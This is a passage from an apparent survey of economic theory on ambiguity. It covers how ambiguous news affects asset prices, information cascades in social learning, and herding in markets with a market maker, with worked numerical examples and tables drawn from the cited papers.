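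A Bayesian who believed bad signals were more reliable than good ones would price shares just as the ambiguity-averse traders do. Epstein and Schneider concede that every model of this type has an equivalent Bayesian model. They reply that nobody would hold such a belief before seeing the news, and that the Bayesian model would give wrong predictions if the quality of information changed.

### Risk aversion and prices that jump

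Risk-averse traders have a second reason to care about v, because an unreliable report leaves them with more risk. *Ambiguous Information, Portfolio Inertia, and Excess Volatility* (Illeditsch, 2011) showed that such traders may not adjust their holdings when the price changes after surprising news, and that a small change in the news can move the price drastically. Both effects appear in the example once its traders are risk averse.

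Let a trader with a constant risk aversion of 1 hold h shares bought at a price p. For a given γ, her position is worth

h(m + γs − p) − ½h²(1 − γ).

The last term is the cost of the risk that remains after the report. A higher γ reduces that risk, which helps her, but it also makes her give bad news more weight, which hurts her. The two effects cancel when h = −2s, so after a surprise of −0.5 she is indifferent to γ if she holds one share. If she holds fewer, her worst case is that the report is accurate, and if she holds more, it is that the report is noise. Because one share protects her against both, she holds exactly one at any price between m − 0.88 and m − 0.67.

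Suppose there is one share for each trader. After a surprise of −0.49, traders fear that the news is noisy, and the price is 0.87 below m. After a surprise of −0.51, they fear that it is accurate, which would leave them with less risk, and the price is only 0.67 below m. Slightly worse news therefore raises the price by 0.20. This jump occurs only if traders keep both ends of the range, as they do under prior-by-prior updating. A maximum likelihood trader has a single γ after each report, which changes smoothly with the surprise, so her price does not jump.

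### Bad news that leaves the price unchanged

Illeditsch, Ganguli and Condie, in *Information Inertia*, published in 2021, changed what traders are unsure about. In their model, traders know how the signal and the dividend are each distributed, and are ambiguous only about the correlation ρ between them. They apply Bayes' rule to every correlation in a range. Take a dividend with variance 1, a signal with variance 1, a risk aversion of 1, and correlations from 0.4 to 0.8. For a known ρ the price is

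m + ρs − (1 − ρ²).

The holder of one share fears most the correlation that minimizes ρs − ½(1 − ρ²), which is ρ = −s whenever −s lies in the range. With this correlation, the terms in s cancel in the price, so for every signal between −0.8 and −0.4 the price is m − 1, the same as with no news. Worse news lowers the expected dividend, but it also raises the correlation that traders fear, which lowers the remaining risk by exactly as much.

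| Signal | Price relative to m, ρ from 0.4 to 0.8 | Price relative to m, ρ known to be 0.6 | Average later gain if ρ is really 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −0.44 | −0.04 | 1.04 |
| 0 | −0.84 | −0.64 | 0.84 |
| −0.4 | −1.00 | −0.88 | 0.76 |
| −0.8 | −1.00 | −1.12 | 0.52 |
| −2 | −1.96 | −1.84 | 0.76 |

If traders knew ρ, they would earn 0.64 on average after the signal, whatever the signal was. When they don't know ρ, the average later gain falls as the news gets worse, down to a signal of −0.8, so the price keeps drifting in the direction of the news. Below −0.8 the pattern reverses, and the gain rises as the news gets worse.

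In this example the price does not react to about 27% of bad signals. Illeditsch and colleagues estimate the effect more realistically by assuming that investors predict stock returns from the dividend–price ratio. With 84 years of data and a 99% confidence interval for the correlation, an investor leaves her holding unchanged after 8% to 20% of bad signals. The price stays exactly flat only with normal distributions and this form of risk aversion. Under other assumptions, including smooth ambiguity, it reacts weakly to bad news.

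Full Bayesian and maximum likelihood updating give the same result here. The signal has the same distribution whatever the correlation, so a maximum likelihood trader also keeps the whole range of correlations, as with the announcement "not red" in Ellsberg's urn. More data on signals paired with later dividends could narrow this range, which would also narrow the flat stretch.

The two models give the same result for good news, but moderately bad news moves the price too much in one and too little in the other. Traders update prior by prior in both models, and the difference comes mostly from risk. If traders are risk neutral, or the news concerns one small firm whose risk they can diversify away, the price no longer underreacts to moderately bad news. The first reaction to such news should therefore be weak when it concerns the whole market and strong when it concerns a single firm.

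Traders in the correlation model also demand an ambiguity premium before the signal arrives. In the example, this premium is 0.14, on top of an ordinary risk premium of 1. It shrinks towards zero as risk aversion grows, because very risk-averse traders always fear the lowest correlation and so have no doubt about which one to use. Illeditsch and colleagues connect the premium with the high returns that stocks earn around scheduled announcements on inflation, unemployment, interest rates and company earnings.

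### The equity premium

Markus Leippold, Fabio Trojani and Paolo Vanini asked in 2008 whether learning from ambiguous information could explain the high average return on stocks. In *Learning and Asset Prices Under Ambiguous Information*, investors trade continuously and use a set of models to infer the economy's unobserved growth rate. As with the changing urns, more data never eliminate the ambiguity.

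They found that ambiguity lowers stock prices if and only if investors' elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures their willingness to move spending from one year to another, is above one. To see why, take investors with power utility, who discount the future at 4% a year, and ignore the small effect of risk. The ratio of price to dividend is then 1/(0.04 + (a − 1)g), where g is the growth rate and 1/a is the elasticity. If investors lower their worst-case growth from 2% to 1%, the effect depends on a:

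- with an elasticity of 2, the ratio falls from 33 to 29;
- with an elasticity of 0.5, the ratio rises from 17 to 20.

Investors who are reluctant to shift spending over time respond to a gloomy forecast by trying to save more, which drives prices up. If investors are more willing to shift spending, with an elasticity of intertemporal substitution above one, ambiguity raises the equity premium and stock volatility and lowers the safe interest rate, as needed to match the data. Many studies estimate this elasticity to be well below one, but Leippold and colleagues argue that the usual regressions are biased downwards when investors face ambiguity, so a low estimate is compatible with a true value above one.

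Requiring an elasticity above one has a further drawback in their model. With power utility, it implies a relative risk aversion below one, so ordinary risk adds almost nothing to the premium and nearly all of it has to come from ambiguity that never goes away. Epstein and Schneider's account of September 2001 makes the same assumption, with a risk aversion of one half. Ju and Miao's *Ambiguity, Learning, and Asset Returns* avoids the restriction by using separate parameters for elasticity and risk aversion.

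### Laboratory markets

In a laboratory, an experimenter can set how reliable the news is without telling traders, which nobody can do on a stock exchange. Bao, Duffy and Zhu (2025), in *Information Ambiguity, Market Institutions, and Asset Prices*, did this to test whether prices overreact to bad news and underreact to good news. They compared what happened when participants only predicted the asset's value, when they submitted orders that the experimenters cleared at a single price (a call market), and when they could make and accept offers to buy and sell at any time (a double auction).

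The asymmetry was strongest when people made individual predictions, weaker in the call market and weakest in the double auction, where sellers had the opposite asymmetry to buyers and the two cancelled out. Worst-case reasoning can explain the difference, because a seller does badly if the share turns out to be worth a lot and so should take good news seriously and doubt bad news. In the example with one report, a seller's price would rise by 0.67 after a surprise of +1, while a buyer's would rise by 0.25. After a surprise of −1, the seller's price would fall by 0.25 and the buyer's by 0.67. The midpoint moves by 0.46 in both cases, so a price set there would react equally to good and bad news.

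These results count against maximum likelihood as a description of the predictions, since it implies that they would be symmetric. They also show how much the theory depends on the assumption that everyone who sets the price owns the asset and wants it to do well. That assumption is reasonable for the stock market as a whole, where somebody must hold every share, but less so for a busy market in which many traders are selling. The experiment cannot distinguish between people worrying about the worst case and people giving bad news more weight simply because they dislike it.

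### Earnings announcements

Company earnings provide a field test because researchers can measure the surprise against analysts' forecasts. *Asymmetric Responses to Earnings News* (Williams 2015) compares how share prices responded to good and bad earnings news after changes in the VIX, an index of the US stock market volatility implied by option prices. Investors gave more weight to bad news than to good after the VIX rose, and equal weight to both after it fell.

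The first finding is what Epstein and Schneider's model predicts if a rise in the VIX widens the range of reliabilities that investors consider possible. The second fits the model only if a fall in the VIX nearly closes that range, which seems unlikely when the fall is modest. The VIX also reflects risk as well as ambiguity, because it measures expected volatility. And if bad earnings reports really are more informative than good ones in anxious times, a plain Bayesian would show the same pattern. The study therefore casts doubt on a symmetric rule such as maximum likelihood as a description of the whole market, but it can't establish which of the other rules investors follow.

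The one-report model has more trouble explaining prices in the weeks after an announcement. If the true v is 1, a surprise of +1 raises the expected dividend by 0.5 but the price by only 0.25, so the price should rise further later. A surprise of −1 lowers the expected dividend by 0.5 but the price by 0.67, so the price should rebound. As long as the true variance lies in the range, the model never produces a further fall after bad news. But prices keep moving in the direction of an earnings surprise after bad news as well as good, a well-known pattern called post-earnings-announcement drift.

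The correlation model does better on this point. Illeditsch and colleagues cite Hui and Yeung, who found that the drift after analysts revise their forecasts comes from industry-wide news and that firm-specific news produces none. A model in which investors ignore only undiversifiable bad news would predict this. They also cite studies in which the drift is larger for young and small firms, and for firms on which analysts disagree. *Ambiguity, Market Underreaction, and Post-Earnings Announcement Drifts* (2024) reports that investors underreact more to the earnings news of firms with high ambiguity and look up less information about those firms around the announcement. The fewer lookups suggest a simpler explanation for part of the drift, which is that some investors may not have read the news yet. Investors in the models see every report and decide how far to trust it.

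## Social learning: when people copy others and ignore their own information

Someone choosing between two unfamiliar restaurants can look at where other people are eating. Their choices are evidence about which is better, but she does not know how good their information was, and some of them may only have copied earlier diners. The standard theory of such copying, however, assumes that everyone knows how reliable everyone else's information is.

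### The standard cascade

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines a hundred people who choose in turn between restaurants A and B. Before anyone gets a signal, A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person then gets one equally reliable private signal. Ninety-nine of the signals favour B, but the person whose signal favours A happens to choose first, and she goes to A. The second person infers the first person's signal, which cancels her own, so she relies on the initial 51% and also goes to A. She would have gone there with either signal, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and reasons the same way, as does everyone after her. All hundred eat at A, although their signals together make it practically certain that B is better.

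In an information cascade, people act the same way whatever their private information. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculated how often cascades lead to the wrong choice when two options are initially equally likely to be better. Each signal is right with probability p, and anyone who is indifferent tosses a coin. The first person follows her signal. The second does the same if her signal agrees with the first choice, and otherwise tosses a coin. If both choose A, the third person knows that the first signal favoured A and that the second probably did too. Together these outweigh even a contrary signal of her own, so she chooses A whatever her signal. If the first two choose differently, the third person is in the same position as the first.

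After an even number n of people, the probability that no cascade has begun is (p − p²)^(n/2). The eventual cascade is on the better option with probability

p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

When each person's own signal is right 70% of the time (p = 0.7), a cascade starts within ten people in all but about 0.04% of cases, and it is right 75% of the time. A late arrival who could see all the earlier signals would almost always be right, so copying the crowd gives less than a fifth of the possible gain over using one's own signal alone. A cascade rests on so little evidence that a modest public report can overturn it, which Bikhchandani and colleagues offer as a reason why fashions change abruptly.

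### Signals of limited and unlimited strength

The strength of a signal is its likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing it if A is better divided by the probability of seeing it if B is better. Signals are bounded if this ratio always lies between two positive numbers, and unbounded if it can come arbitrarily close to zero and grow arbitrarily large. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, found that people who choose in turn are certain to end up choosing the better option if and only if their signals are unbounded.

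Unbounded signals are enough for people to eventually learn which option is better. If public confidence in A settled at a moderate level, some people would still get signals strong enough to make them choose B, and this would happen more often if B were really better. Each choice would therefore reveal about as much as the last, and an endless series of them would show which option was better, so confidence could not stay moderate. If signals are bounded, confidence can reach a level that no signal can overturn, and learning stops.

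With bounded signals, a herd can also form without a cascade. Suppose a signal s between 0 and 1 is uniformly distributed if B is better and has density 1/2 + s if A is better, so its likelihood ratio runs from 1/2 to 3/2. Let l be the likelihood ratio of all the choices so far. A person chooses A if (1/2 + s) · l is above 1, so each further choice of A changes l to 0.75l + 0.5. Starting from 1, a run of A choices raises l to 1.25, 1.44, 1.58 and on towards 2, the level at which even the strongest contrary signal would not matter, but l never reaches it. Each person could still break the run, but the chance of this shrinks so quickly that eventually some run lasts forever. If the herd is on A, it is wrong one time in three. Smith and Sørensen call this a limit cascade.

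With two states of the world, the starting probabilities do not affect whether people eventually learn, provided that neither is zero. Xiaoyu Chen (2026), in *Herding with Multiple States*, shows that they can matter when there are three states. In one example, action A is right in states 1 and 3, and action B is right in state 2. People can herd on the wrong action if states 1 and 3 are equally likely at the start. With the same signals, they eventually learn for nearly all other starting probabilities at which signals still affect choices.

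### Ambiguity about other people's signals

Jaden Yang Chen's *Sequential Learning under Informational Ambiguity* drops the assumption that people know how well informed others are. Each person knows how reliable her own signal is but considers a set of possible signal processes for each predecessor. She updates her beliefs prior by prior and chooses the action with the highest worst-case expected payoff (maxmin).

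Suppose that the two options start level and that λ is the likelihood ratio of her own signal. Depending on the processes she assumes, the choices she has seen have a likelihood ratio anywhere from l_min to l_max. Her probability that A is better therefore runs from λl_min/(1 + λl_min) to λl_max/(1 + λl_max). If the right choice pays 1 and the wrong one 0, choosing A is worth the lowest of these probabilities, and choosing B is worth one minus the highest. She chooses A if

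λl_min / (1 + λl_min) > 1 / (1 + λl_max).

Multiplying out and cancelling λl_min from both sides leaves

λl_min · λl_max > 1.

She follows a crowd at A when the product of the lowest and highest likelihood ratios, with her own signal included, exceeds 1. Chen defines the average likelihood ratio r as the square root of l_min · l_max, so the test becomes λr > 1. Anyone can calculate r from the public choices, so everyone knows that a predecessor who faced r chose A only if her own signal's ratio was above 1/r. After each new choice, r changes to

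r × √(highest likelihood ratio of that choice × lowest likelihood ratio of that choice),

where the highest and lowest are taken over the processes in the set.

The test is equivalent to asking whether the midpoint of her range of probabilities is above one half. It does not depend on caution, because someone who judged each option by its best case would apply the same test. When there are only two options, her choice depends on which processes stay in the range, and the updating rule determines which ones do.

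### Why the crowd prevails

Let γ be the highest likelihood ratio any signal can have, and suppose people think a predecessor's signal could be anything from worthless to that strong. Take γ = 7/3, the strength of a signal that is right 70% of the time, and a diner whose own signal favours B with that strength. If she joins the crowd at A, her worst case is that the others' signals were worthless. She has then gone against her own signal and is right with probability 0.3, however many people are at A. If she goes to B, her worst case is that everyone ahead of her had a signal of full strength for A. Her chance of being right then falls as the crowd grows, from 0.5 with one person ahead of her to 0.3 with two and 0.16 with three, as long as each of them used their own signal.

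Chen proves that a cascade is almost certain if there is enough ambiguity, whatever the true process. The set just described shows how this happens. After one choice of A, the likelihood ratios run from 1 to γ, so r is √γ. A second A takes r to γ. Even the strongest contrary signal then leaves a diner only indifferent, and we assume she follows the crowd, so a cascade starts. If the second person chooses B instead, her signal must have had a ratio below 1/√γ. Her choice is therefore stronger evidence than the first, and r falls to γ^(−1/4), favouring B. Two more choices of B would then start a cascade on B. Three identical choices in a row are always enough to start a cascade, and such a run eventually occurs.

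These cascades need not be worse than the standard ones. If every signal is in fact right 70% of the time, they settle on the better restaurant about 86% of the time, compared with 75% in the standard model. Most of the difference arises because the second diner does not fully trust the first, so she follows her own signal where a standard diner would toss a coin. If standard diners followed their own signals when indifferent, their cascades would be right about 84% of the time. Ambiguity does more harm when signals are unbounded, because people who knew how the signals worked would then have learned the truth.

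### When slight ambiguity is enough

Slight ambiguity can turn a limit cascade into a full one. In the example where l rises towards 2, suppose the diners think each predecessor may have used a slightly different source, in which one signal in fifty has the maximum possible strength. Under that source, each further choice of A multiplies the likelihood ratio by at least 1.005, even when almost nobody could still break the run. The average ratio r then passes 2 after fourteen choices of A in a row, and private signals stop mattering. A diner who was sure of this source would also end up in a cascade, but she only needs to consider it possible. Behaviour changes little, because even without the ambiguity fewer than one diner in a hundred would have gone against the crowd by then.

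With unbounded signals, a slight ambiguity can do more harm. Chen considers processes in which the chance that a signal favours the truth by a factor of more than k is proportional to k^(−α) when k is large. A low α means that very strong signals are fairly common. If the set contains finitely many such processes with different values of α, people are certain to learn the truth if and only if two conditions hold:

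- no α in the set is below the true one;
- at least one α in the set is below the true one plus 1.

The first condition prevents wrong herds. Let a be the lowest α that people consider. In a long run of n wrong choices, r grows roughly like n^(1/a), so the next person breaks the run with a probability proportional to n^(−α/a). If a equals the true α, this probability is proportional to 1/n, which has an infinite sum, so someone is sure to break the run. If a is half the true α, it is proportional to 1/n², which has a finite sum, so the wrong run can last for ever. The same is true for any a below the true α, that is, whenever people consider it possible that strong signals are even slightly more common than they are.

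The second condition prevents endless switching. If every α in the set exceeds the true α by 1 or more, people think each choice reveals very little. They grow confident so slowly that misleading signals keep interrupting even correct runs, and the choices never settle. For instance, if the true α is 1, people who consider 1 and 3 learn the truth, those who consider 0.9 and 1 may herd on the wrong option, and those who consider only 2 and 3 never agree.

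A Bayesian can be unsure about the quality of signals without this risk. In *Learning about Informativeness* (Huang 2024), people have a single prior over whether their common source of signals is informative or pure noise. The two states of the world are initially equally likely, so acting on noise does them no harm, and they always act as if the source were informative. If it is, and signals are unbounded, they all eventually choose correctly, though they may never be sure of it. The comparison is not exact, because Huang's people doubt their own signals as well as everyone else's.

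Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, point out that no data can show whether strong signals are very rare or absent. In the standard theory, long-run behaviour therefore depends on something nobody can check. Chen's theory has the advantage that this dependence disappears with enough ambiguity, but its predictions depend instead on the set of processes people consider possible, which is also hard to observe.

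### Staying out, gambling and tossing a coin

Attitudes to ambiguity matter when there are more than two options. Suppose that people can also stay at home, which pays 1/2 whichever restaurant is better, and that they consider every signal process possible, including perfect information. If the first person chooses A, the second thinks the first may have known everything or nothing, so she goes to A if her own signal favours it and otherwise stays at home. Once someone stays at home, later people cannot rule out that she had near-certain evidence for B. The probability they give to A being better then ranges from 0 to 1, and they all stay at home whatever their own signals. Chen proves that, in general, ambiguity-averse people eventually choose only the options with the highest minimum payoff. People who love ambiguity judge each option by its best case and eventually choose only those with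 the highest maximum payoff, here the restaurants.

Chen suggests that this could explain why people do not take part in some activity, similar to the conclusion about investors who hold no stocks. In the standard model, an outside option matters only in a knife-edge case. In Chu (2024), informed traders in a market similarly stop trading if they face enough ambiguity.

Tossing a coin can also protect people from ambiguity, as it did with the bets on black and yellow in Ellsberg's urn, if they apply the worst case to the whole gamble. A fair toss then picks the better restaurant half the time, whichever one that is, so a diner chooses a restaurant outright only if every process she considers favours it. In the example with signals of strength up to γ, one choice of A and a later choice of B leave everyone unsure. From then on, each diner tosses a coin and ignores her own signal. Half go to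 each restaurant, so an observer would see lasting disagreement and might not realise that learning had stopped.

Chen's results are less complete when there are more than two states, but with enough ambiguity of one particular kind, the second person copies the first.

### Two diners at A

All of these results assume full Bayesian updating. An example shows what happens under another rule. At the start, A and B were equally likely to be better. Two diners each chose A without seeing the other's choice. A third diner has a signal favouring B that she knows is right 70% of the time. She thinks the other two both had signals that were right either 50% of the time, which would make them worthless, or 65% of the time.

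| Precision of the others' signals | Probability that both choose A | Chance that A is better, given their choices | Probability of both choices and her signal | Chance that A is better, given everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.30 |
| 0.65 | 0.273 | 0.78 | 0.106 | 0.60 |

A full Bayesian keeps both rows. Choosing A is worth 0.30 to her and choosing B is worth 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, so she follows her signal. Chen's test gives the same answer. Her signal has a likelihood ratio of 3/7, and the others' choices have a ratio of either 1 or (0.65/0.35)² = 3.45. The product of the two combined ratios is (3/7)² × 1 × 3.45 = 0.63, which is below 1.

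Now suppose that she applies maximum likelihood to the two choices before her own signal arrives. Two choices of A are more likely if the others' precision is 0.65 than if it is 0.5, because well-informed people tend to agree. She therefore rules out 0.5 and does not reconsider it when her signal arrives. Her signal lowers the chance that A is better from 0.78 to 0.60, so she chooses A.

If she applies maximum likelihood to the choices and her signal together, she rejects 0.65, because its likelihood is 0.106, compared with 0.125 for 0.5. She then treats the others' choices as uninformative, puts the probability that A is better at 0.30, and chooses B.

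The order matters because her signal is also evidence about the other diners. If they were well informed, their agreement would suggest that A is better, and a signal for B would have a probability of only 39%, compared with 50% if they knew nothing. Her signal thus favours a precision of 0.5 by more than the two choices favoured the higher one. A diner who repeats the test on everything she knows, as in Epstein and Schneider's model, can use this evidence, but one who has already discarded 0.5 cannot. A diner who learns her own signal before she sees the crowd also ends up at B, because the signal alone is equally likely under both precisions and leads her to discard neither.

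| Rule | Diners at A needed before she ignores her signal |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, crowd first | 2 |
| Full Bayesian updating | 3 |
| Maximum likelihood, crowd and signal together | 4 |

Maximum likelihood makes her follow two diners only if she applies it almost strictly. With a likelihood threshold below about 0.92, she would still consider both precisions possible after seeing the crowd, and would go to B. A Bayesian would go to A only if she gave the 65% precision a weight of more than 71%. Following the crowd is also the riskier mistake, because it lowers her chance of being right from 70% to 30% if the others knew nothing, whereas ignoring a well-informed crowd lowers it from 60% to 40%. *Non-Bayesian updating in a social learning experiment* studies in the laboratory how people combine someone else's choice with their own signal.

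### Agreement in a queue

The two diners in this case chose alone, so their agreement was a sign of good information. If the second had seen the first choose, she might have copied the choice, and she would always have done so if her signal were worthless (precision 0.5). The probability of two choices of A would then rise to 0.5 if precision is 0.5, compared with 0.273 if it is 0.65. A third diner who applied maximum likelihood to the crowd first would therefore drop 0.65 and follow her own signal after all.

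The same reasoning prevents Chen's cascade in the example with signals of strength up to γ, if everyone applies maximum likelihood to the choices before considering her own signal. The probability of a run of A is highest, at one half, if nobody after the first diner had a signal strong enough to break it. Diners therefore treat every later choice of A as copying, which carries no information, and r stays at √γ however long the run becomes. With γ = 7/3, any diner whose contrary signal is right more than about 60% of the time goes to B, even if a thousand people are at A. Under full Bayesian updating, two people at A were enough to make her ignore her own signal, because she could not rule out that both had signals of full strength.

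The cascade returns when the likelihood test is less strict. Under the theory that the first two diners both had signals of full strength, their choices have a probability of 0.29, which is 58% of the maximum. A diner with a threshold of 0.5 keeps that theory, so two choices of A are again enough to make her ignore her own signal.

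## Herding in markets where prices adjust

A restaurant charges the same price however many people eat there, so following the crowd costs nothing extra, whereas a share becomes more expensive as people buy it. Avery and Zemsky (1998) showed in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* that this price adjustment is enough to prevent the simple cascades of the restaurant model.

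### A price that moves after every trade

In the simplest version, a share is worth either 0 or 1. Traders arrive one at a time, and each may buy a share, sell one or do nothing. Each informed trader has a private signal that is right with probability q. The rest, called noise traders, buy, sell or do nothing at random. A market maker with no private information sets the price at the probability that the share is worth 1, given all the trades so far.

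Suppose past purchases have raised the price to 0.90, and the next trader gets a bad signal that is right 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, she believes the share is worth 1 with probability 0.36/0.42 = 0.86. A diner who was 86% sure that the crowd had chosen the better restaurant would follow it, but the trader sells because the price is higher than 0.86. The price already reflects the crowd's information, so only her own signal can make her valuation differ from it. Each informed trade therefore adds information, and the price eventually approaches the share's true value.

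The market maker loses money to informed traders, so he quotes two prices. The ask, at which he sells, is the share's expected value if the next trader buys, and the bid, at which he buys, is its expected value if the next trader sells. With a price of 0.50, 30% of traders informed and q = 0.6, the ask is 0.54 and the bid 0.46. Informed traders value the share at 0.60 or 0.40, so they still trade. The spread is always narrower than the gap between their values, because an order may come from a noise trader and is therefore weaker evidence than a signal.

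Herding can return without ambiguity if traders face additional kinds of uncertainty. Avery and Zemsky found that it arises when traders also do not know whether the share's value has changed, but the market takes the herding into account and prices need not be distorted. If the quality of traders' information is uncertain as well, herding can badly misprice a share for a short time.

*Herding in financial markets* (2019) shows that three possible values can be enough for herding. If a share is equally likely to be worth 0, 1/2 or 1, and a signal has a probability of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5 in the three cases, a trader who receives the signal values the share at 0.46, below the price of 0.50, and sells. If later trades change the public probabilities to 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60, the price rises to 0.775, but she values the share at 0.87 and buys. Her signal is mainly evidence against the middle value,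 which raises her valuation once 0 is unlikely.

### Beliefs mixed with the best and worst outcomes

Ford, Kelsey and Pang (2013), in *Information and ambiguity*, kept the two-value market and made the informed traders ambiguous. Their traders have neo-additive capacities, which mix an ordinary probability with extra weight on the best and worst outcomes. If p is the trader's probability that the share is worth 1, she values it at

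(1 − δ)p + δα.

Here δ measures how little she trusts p, and α measures her optimism. She puts a share α of the weight δ on the best outcome and the rest on the worst, which adds nothing because it is worth 0.

When she receives a signal S, she updates p by Bayes' rule, leaves α alone and raises δ to

δ / (δ + (1 − δ) · Pr(S)).

This is the generalised Bayesian rule, which is equivalent to full Bayesian updating. Her set of priors gives a weight of 1 − δ to one known process and δ to a process she knows nothing about, as with the coin that was 99% certain to be fair. She gets the same value if she updates every prior in that set, then gives the best case a weight of α and the worst case 1 − α.

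The table shows what happens when 30% of traders are informed, q is 0.6, δ starts at 0.3 and α is 0.5.

| Price | Bid and ask | Bayesian with bad news | Bayesian with good news | Ambiguous with bad news | Ambiguous with good news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.18, 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 0.50 | 0.46, 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 0.77, 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

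At a price of 0.50 the ambiguous traders behave like Bayesians. At 0.20 they buy even with bad news, and at 0.80 they sell even with good news, because part of their valuation stays at one half whatever the price. Ford and colleagues call such trades herding if they follow the price trend and contrarian if they go against it.

With bad news, the trader in the table buys below 0.32 and sells above 0.47. Between those prices she does nothing, since her value lies between the bid and the ask. Ford and colleagues describe such gaps as a breakdown of the market. Without a spread she would buy at any price below 0.39, so the spread makes trades against a trader's own signal rarer. More ambiguity widens the price ranges in which such trades occur, and more pessimism leads to more selling on good news and less buying on bad. The main example in the working version (Ford, Kelsey and Pang 2008) has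 better-informed traders (q = 0.7, and half of all traders informed). Those with bad news buy below about 0.29, and those with good news sell above about 0.74.

They also show how a crash could end. The price falls from 0.75 to 0.53 after two sales, one by an informed trader who ignores good news and one by a noise trader. If the next trader has good news and an optimism of at least 0.7, she buys, however little she trusts her probabilities.

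### Whether the crowd changes anyone's mind

Boortz (2016), in *Irrational Exuberance and Herding in Financial Markets*, objects to this definition of herding. Suppose a trader with bad news would buy at a price of 0.10, and still buys after the price rises to 0.20. Ford and colleagues would say that she has joined a herd. Boortz, like Avery and Zemsky, counts a trade as herding only if the crowd made the trader switch, so she would have to be someone who would have sold at the start and buys because the price has since risen.

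Under this definition, traders with a fixed α never herd. The value that a trader with bad news puts on the share, plotted against its price, is a curve that bends upwards. At the initial price her value is below the price, since she sells at first, and when the price is 1 her value is at most 1. A straight line between those two points never rises above the price, and the curve between them lies below the line, so she never buys after a rise. She may well buy after a fall, since with the numbers in the table she values the share at 0.21 or more however low the price goes. Boortz attributes both results to the generalised Bayesian rule, because that rule keeps α fixed.

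Herding requires a trader's optimism, α, to rise faster than the price. A trader with bad news values the share at a weighted average of her Bayesian estimate and α, with weight δ on α. Her Bayesian estimate is always below the bid, so the average can exceed the ask only if α does. In Boortz's example, δ is 0.5 and α is 0.40 when the price is 0.50. When the price reaches 0.75, α is 0.83, so she values the share at 0.782, just above the ask of 0.778, and buys. δ must also be large enough, because a trader who trusts her probabilities gives α little weight. If α approaches 1 as the price does, Boortz's condition guarantees herding in this market when δ is above 0.23.

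Boortz defends the assumption of rising optimism by analogy with evidence that investors become less risk-averse in booms. The assumption is plausible, but it makes the herding more a result of changing moods than of ambiguity. Boortz acknowledges that traders would herd without any ambiguity if their attitude to risk changed with the price in the same way.

The meaning of α causes another difficulty. Boortz says that selling means selling short, and a short seller's best outcome is a worthless share. If the trader really put 83% of her doubt on the best outcome of any position, she would expect to gain about 0.40 by selling short at 0.75 and almost nothing by buying. To produce herding, α has to stand for optimism about this share, not for a general liking of ambiguity. (When α is 0.5, as in the table, the two readings give the same values.)

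### How often the price ends up wrong

Boortz assumes that the market maker knows the traders' preferences. Once informed traders all buy or all sell whatever their signals, he learns nothing from their orders, and the price freezes. If this happens when rises outnumber falls by n, or the reverse, the probability that the price has frozen on the wrong side of its starting point is

1 / (1 + Lⁿ),

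where L is the probability of a rise when the share is worth 1 divided by the probability of a rise when it is worth 0. With the numbers used here L is 0.413/0.353 = 1.17.

| | Optimism rises with the price | Optimism fixed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Herding | Contrarian |
| Initial δ | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| n | 7 | 5 |
| Price when it freezes | 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.31 or 0.69 |
| Chance of being on the wrong side | 25% | 31% |

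(Boortz gives n as four in the contrarian case, but the formulas give five.) These probabilities match the frozen prices. A share whose price freezes at 0.75 is worthless one time in four, so the price is unbiased even though learning stops too early.

The price can become biased if the market maker misjudges the traders. In a second version of Boortz's model, the market maker thinks that some traders may be ordinary Bayesians, when none are. He therefore keeps treating their orders as new information, and a herd can move the price all the way to the wrong value. Boortz proves bounds on the probability of a wrong herd, which are 25% and 38% in this example. In one simulation of 2,000 trading periods, the price of a worthless share was well above 0.9 by period 800 and kept rising. In another, Boortz removed the ambiguity after period 800, but the price began to correct only around period 1,000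 and took about 300 more periods to finish.

Contrarian traders have the opposite effect. They all sell when the price gets high enough and all buy when it gets low enough, so the price keeps returning to the middle and never settles on either value. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier paper by Ford and colleagues, *Ambiguity in Financial Markets*, which concludes that mispricing can only be short-term and that the market is efficient in the long run. The traders in that paper also have fixed attitudes, and at a price of 0.80 every informed trader in the table sells, even if the share is worth 1.

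### When informed traders stay out

A cautious trader in these models sells when she distrusts her information. That makes sense if she already owns the share. If she has to sell short, her worst case is that the share is worth 1, so she may prefer not to trade, like Dow and Werlang's investor.

Chu (2024), in *Ambiguity and informativeness of (non-)trading*, studies ambiguity-averse traders with sets of priors. Informed traders generally randomise between trading and staying out, and they trade less often as ambiguity grows. With enough ambiguity, only noise traders place orders, so trades carry no information. A decision not to trade can itself be informative if good and bad signals differ in accuracy. Enough ambiguity still stops learning when traders can choose how much to trade.

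If the accuracy of signals is ambiguous, trading can also make public beliefs more ambiguous over time, and learning fails in the long run. Chu's abstract does not link this result to an updating rule, but full Bayesian updating can produce it. Suppose that 30% of traders are informed and follow their signals, which are right between 55% and 75% of the time. This accuracy may differ from trader to trader. The public starts with a probability of exactly 0.5. After ten purchases and ten sales, that probability ranges from 0.04 to 0.96, because either the buyers or the sellers may have had the more accurate signals.

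### Likelihood-based rules in these markets

None of these papers solves its model with a likelihood-based rule, and no published model of trading against a market maker seems to do so. Ford and colleagues considered the Dempster–Shafer rule, the counterpart of maximum likelihood for their kind of beliefs. They rejected it because it changes α, which represents optimism, and they see optimism as a personal trait that news should not alter.

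The choice of updating rule strongly affects trading. The Dempster–Shafer formula removes the optimistic part of neo-additive beliefs, so one signal turns any trader into a pure pessimist. With the table's numbers, a trader with good news would value the share at 0.42 when the price is 0.50, and would sell. She would sell at any price above about 0.29 and do nothing below it. A trader with bad news would always sell. No informed trader would ever buy, so the contrarian buying that Boortz derives would disappear. The two rules agree for a trader who was a pure pessimist from the start.

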